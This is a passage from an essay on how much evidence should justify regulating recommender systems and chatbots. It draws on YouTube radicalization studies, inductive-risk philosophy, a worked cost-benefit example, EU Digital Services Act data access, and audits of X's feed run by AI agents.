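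Casper and colleagues base their proposed solution on a distinction between two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, much as food laws ban certain ingredients. Process rules govern how developers work, much as food laws require nutrition labels. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they can produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 goals for process rules, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, and regular reports on a system's effects after release. Of the seven jurisdictions the researchers compared, only the European Union required such reports in February 2025.

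They describe the risk of some unnecessary paperwork as "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms. This is convincing for a registration form, but less so for long-term monitoring, which could be expensive and expose private conversations.

Their opponents' position is also milder than it can sound. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which Casper and colleagues criticize as vague, asks for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Many people who hold this view support rules that produce evidence, such as legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. Some also favor if-then agreements, in which governments decide in advance how to respond to particular findings. People can agree on these responses even if they disagree about whether a harm will appear.

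The precautionary principle puts more weight on the danger of waiting. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that precautions carry risks too, so a strict version of the principle would rule out acting as well as waiting. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide might protect some users but leave others with nobody to talk to. Casper and colleagues write that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the principle for AI and oppose acting on speculative estimates of future risks.

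David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, gave a different reason not to wait too long. In 1980 he argued that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. YouTube only partly fits this pattern. Its software remained easy to change, and the company made more than 30 changes in 2019 alone. It was harder to reverse the growth in audiences that creators had built through subscriptions.

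### The cost of being wrong

Philosophers have long debated whether scientists should require more evidence when a mistake would be more serious. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they must. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. We would want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

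Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* extends the argument to choices scientists make earlier in their work. If researchers testing whether a chemical causes cancer in animals set a strict threshold for statistical significance, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. A looser threshold does the opposite. They can reduce both kinds of error only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

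Hosseinmardi's team faced the same trade-off in studying YouTube. It accepted only confident guesses about deleted videos, so it wrongly labeled fewer ordinary videos far right but missed more far-right viewing. That choice would suit someone who worries more about false accusations than about overlooked extremism.

Douglas discusses an objection by the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who held that scientists should let the people who use their results weigh the consequences of error. On this view, a scientist could report that a harm has a 20% probability and let a government decide whether that is high enough to act on. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who settles on 20% is also accepting a hypothesis. Douglas adds that decision-makers never see many of the choices behind the number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees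 with critics that Rudner's argument had flaws, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

The objection still supports publishing a range around an estimate, as Chen and colleagues did for the number of people who followed rabbit holes, because readers with different priorities can then draw their own conclusions. The size of a possible harm can justify acting on a 10% chance of it, but Rudner's argument doesn't make a frightening claim more likely to be true.

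### A worked decision

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its recommender is causing serious harm. If so, a redesign would avoid $100 million of harm over five years. The redesign would cost $30 million over the same period, whether or not the harm is real. These numbers are invented, and putting a price on harm is itself a value judgment, but they show how the reasoning works. The company should act if:

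probability of harm × harm avoided > cost of acting

Here the left side is $20 million (0.2 × $100 million) and the right side is $30 million, so the redesign isn't worthwhile yet. It would be worthwhile if the probability rose above 30% ($30 million ÷ $100 million).

A study is useful for this decision only if its result could change what the company does. Suppose a study would detect real harm 80% of the time and would wrongly report harm 10% of the time when there was none. If the probability of harm is 20% before the study, the study would report harm correctly in 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8) and wrongly in 8% (0.8 × 0.1), or 24% in total. After such a report, the probability of harm would be two-thirds (16 ÷ 24), so the company should go ahead with the redesign.

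On average, the study would lead the company to spend $7.2 million on the redesign (0.24 × 30) and avoid $16 million of harm (0.16 × 100), so it is worth up to $8.8 million. A perfect study would be worth $14 million, but a much weaker one could be worth nothing. If a study caught only 30% of real harms and gave false alarms 20% of the time, a report of harm would raise the probability of harm to just 27%, which is too low to justify the redesign, so the company would keep its recommender unchanged whatever the study found.

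A study is also worth less the longer it takes. If the harm and the costs build up evenly over the five years, a two-year study is worth $5.3 million, because only three years remain to act on its results.

The amount of proof needed depends on the cost of a step and whether the company can undo it:

| Step | Cost | Harm avoided if the harm is real | Probability needed to act now |
|---|---|---|---|
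| Small change that the company can undo | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| Full redesign that the company can undo | $30 million | $100 million | 30% |
| Full redesign that is permanent, with a perfect study due in six months | $30 million | $100 million | 81% |

The permanent redesign requires stronger evidence because a company that acts now gives up the chance to learn first whether the harm is real. If the probability of harm is p, acting now is worth 100p − 30, in millions of dollars. Waiting six months for the study is worth 63p, because if the harm is real, the company can still spend $27 million to avoid $90 million of it. Acting now is better only if p is above 81%. If the company can undo the redesign, it risks only six months of unnecessary costs, so a 30% probability of harm is still enough to justify acting before the study is finished.

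YouTube's January 2019 change covered a small share of videos, and YouTube could have reversed it within days if it had gone wrong. The critics' evidence was too weak to justify abolishing personalized recommendations, but it was probably strong enough to justify a change this small and reversible.

A company can also act and gather evidence at the same time. Testing the redesign on a random tenth of users for six months would cost about $300,000, excluding measurement, and prevent an average of $200,000 of harm. The harm prevented would offset about two-thirds of that cost even if the trial produced no useful information.

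The company may still not choose what is best for society. Bengio and colleagues note that people outside AI companies bear many of the costs of AI harms. If the company would bear a fifth of the $100 million, even certain harm would cost it only $20 million, so it would never choose the redesign for financial reasons.

### What a better measurement plan would contain

The company's study would be worth $8.8 million only if it could detect the harm. No study of YouTube could detect slow radicalization in a small group, but the shortcomings of those studies show what a better study of a recommender or chatbot would need.

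The plan should define the harmful event before anyone collects data, because differing definitions made the YouTube studies hard to compare. For a recommender, the event might be that a new user goes from watching none of the channels on a fixed list to watching them for at least an hour a week within a year. For a chatbot, it might be that a user develops a new delusion, as judged by clinicians who don't know which version of the chatbot the user had.

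The plan should also state which result would count against the claim, which Tufekci's essay did not do. Suppose the harmful event happens to 0.5% of new users under the old version, and critics predict that the new version will double the rate to 1%. A study with about 4,700 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. If the study found a rate of 0.5% in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.3 percentage points. That result would count against the prediction, but it would not rule out a smaller increase.

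The comparison requires a randomized group that stays on the old version. YouTube published no such comparison for its January 2019 changes. The groups should include new users from their first day, because in the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off didn't undo its earlier effects. If researchers suspect that one version is dangerous, independent monitors should be able to stop the trial early, as they can in drug trials. Even a good trial would miss some effects, such as creators making angrier videos because the recommender promotes them. To measure those, a company could introduce the change in some countries before others.

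Researchers would also need a log of everything the system showed each person and what the person chose. The Nielsen records lacked recommendations, and the browser extension used by Chen and colleagues didn't record the homepage or activity on phones. With full logs, researchers could look up the recommendation that first led someone to an extreme channel, even if the person later subscribed. A chatbot's logs are much more private than a list of videos, so researchers should use them only under strict controls.

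A random sample includes too few of the people at greatest risk. If the heaviest viewers of extremist videos make up 0.6% of users, as in Chen and colleagues' study, a random sample of 5,000 would include only about 30 of them. A company could use its logs to find 2,500 of them and compare them with 2,500 other users, then calculate the average for everyone:

overall average = 0.006 × average for heavy viewers + 0.994 × average for other users

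This would make estimates for the heavy viewers about nine times more precise. But it would miss people only beginning to watch extreme videos, so the study would also need a large group of newcomers.

The study should measure beliefs and conduct as well as viewing. Chandio and Nithyanand ran two surveys a year apart, but surveys every month or two could show whether beliefs changed before or after viewing did.

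Finally, the company should save each version of the system and record the date of every change. Nobody outside YouTube can recreate its recommender from before 2019, and Meta's undisclosed emergency measures made the 2020 Facebook experiment harder to interpret. A recommender's output also depends on which videos are available and what other people watch, so the company would need to save samples of both along with the software.

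Companies have a reason to avoid such studies. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns businesses against putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. A company that never measures a harm leaves no record of having known about it. If the law required every large developer to monitor the same harms, staying ignorant would no longer be an advantage.

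### What outsiders can obtain

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The procedure for requesting non-public data took effect on October 29, 2025. In principle, researchers could use it to obtain the recommendation logs that earlier studies lacked. But the law concerns risks in the EU, so it would be less useful for studying the American viewers who took part in most of the YouTube research.

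Even public data on YouTube is much less complete than it appears. In *Forgetful by Design* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina tested the search tool that YouTube provides for software developers and researchers. They ran 11 searches every week for six months, on subjects from obesity to the war in Ukraine. For two of the busiest subjects, the tool found about 450 videos from each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 from each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer from each earlier day. Most of the missing videos were still on YouTube.

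The team also searched for videos about the 2024 European Parliament elections, published in the month before voting ended:

| Date of search | Videos found | Videos that matched the topic's keywords |
|---|---|---|
| June 10 | 8,354 | 2,105 |
| July 15 | 3,035 | 1,246 |
| August 19 | 635 | 500 |

Popular videos also disappeared from the results. Of the ten most viewed videos in the June search, nine still appeared five weeks later, but only five did in later searches. Rieder and colleagues conclude that the tool doesn't meet the requirements of Article 40. A researcher who began studying the elections in August would have missed three-quarters of the relevant videos found in June, and might have concluded there was little discussion of the elections on YouTube.

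Repeating an old search doesn't reliably produce the same videos either. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran identical searches about six past events and topics over 12 weeks. For some of them, the first and last results shared only about 46% of their videos. Searches on narrower topics were more consistent, so researchers may do better to split a broad subject into several specific ones. Starting early and repeating each search also helps. But search results can't show what YouTube recommends, and in 2023 the company withdrew a feature that let researchers request videos related to a given one.

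Volunteers can supply some of the missing recommendations. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, collected records of 567,880,195 recommended videos from 22,722 volunteers, almost 70 times as many recommendations as Chen and colleagues captured. But the volunteers used a tool called RegretsReporter, and the name probably attracted people who were already unhappy with YouTube, so they may not represent ordinary viewers.

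Researchers could also use European law to create a comparison group. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users. Researchers could ask a random half of their volunteers to switch to it. People who switch on their own are a less useful comparison, especially if the setting is hard to find. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, argues in a complaint about YouTube that the law requires platforms to put this option where people see their recommendations, not deep in a menu.

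### Audits run by AI agents

Researchers can now use language models to build sock puppets that react to what they see. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas, which combined census data with the Pew Research Center's political types. For each post, a language model playing the persona chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

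For each persona, the researchers created 80 accounts and randomly divided them into four groups. One was the baseline, and each of the others changed the age, gender or location that X could see. The instructions to the language model stayed the same. To measure the effect of age on toxic posts, for example, the researchers could calculate:

effect of age = average toxicity with the changed age − average toxicity with the original age

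Studies of real people can't separate the effect of the age on a profile from the effect of behavior, because a 55-year-old and a 25-year-old usually differ in both.

Compared with X's chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts. It did not contain significantly more left-leaning posts, and it showed right-leaning personas fewer of them. Changing a persona's age, gender or location had little effect on average. About twice as many personas showed significant effects as chance alone would produce, so roughly half of those effects could be false positives.

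The agents are more realistic than Haroon and colleagues' puppets, which accepted every "Up next" suggestion, and cheaper than large panels of volunteers. But they still depend on how well a language model imitates a person. If the model clicks "like" on fewer angry posts than a real person with the same views would, X may show it fewer of them. Morosini and colleagues point out that such errors cancel out when they compare two accounts with the same persona. The results could still be wrong about real people, though, if X responds differently to their behavior.

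The comparison between feeds may also understate the algorithm's effect. The agents could follow accounts they found through the algorithmic feed, and posts from those accounts would then appear in the chronological feed, so the algorithm may have influenced both.

The personas represent broad groups of Americans, so they are not designed to capture the rare person whom a recommender might radicalize. Researchers could write a persona for a lonely young man like Caleb Cain, but the language model's video choices would be guesses about what would attract him. Each persona's instructions also stay fixed, so the views it simulates would not change even after a thousand extreme videos.
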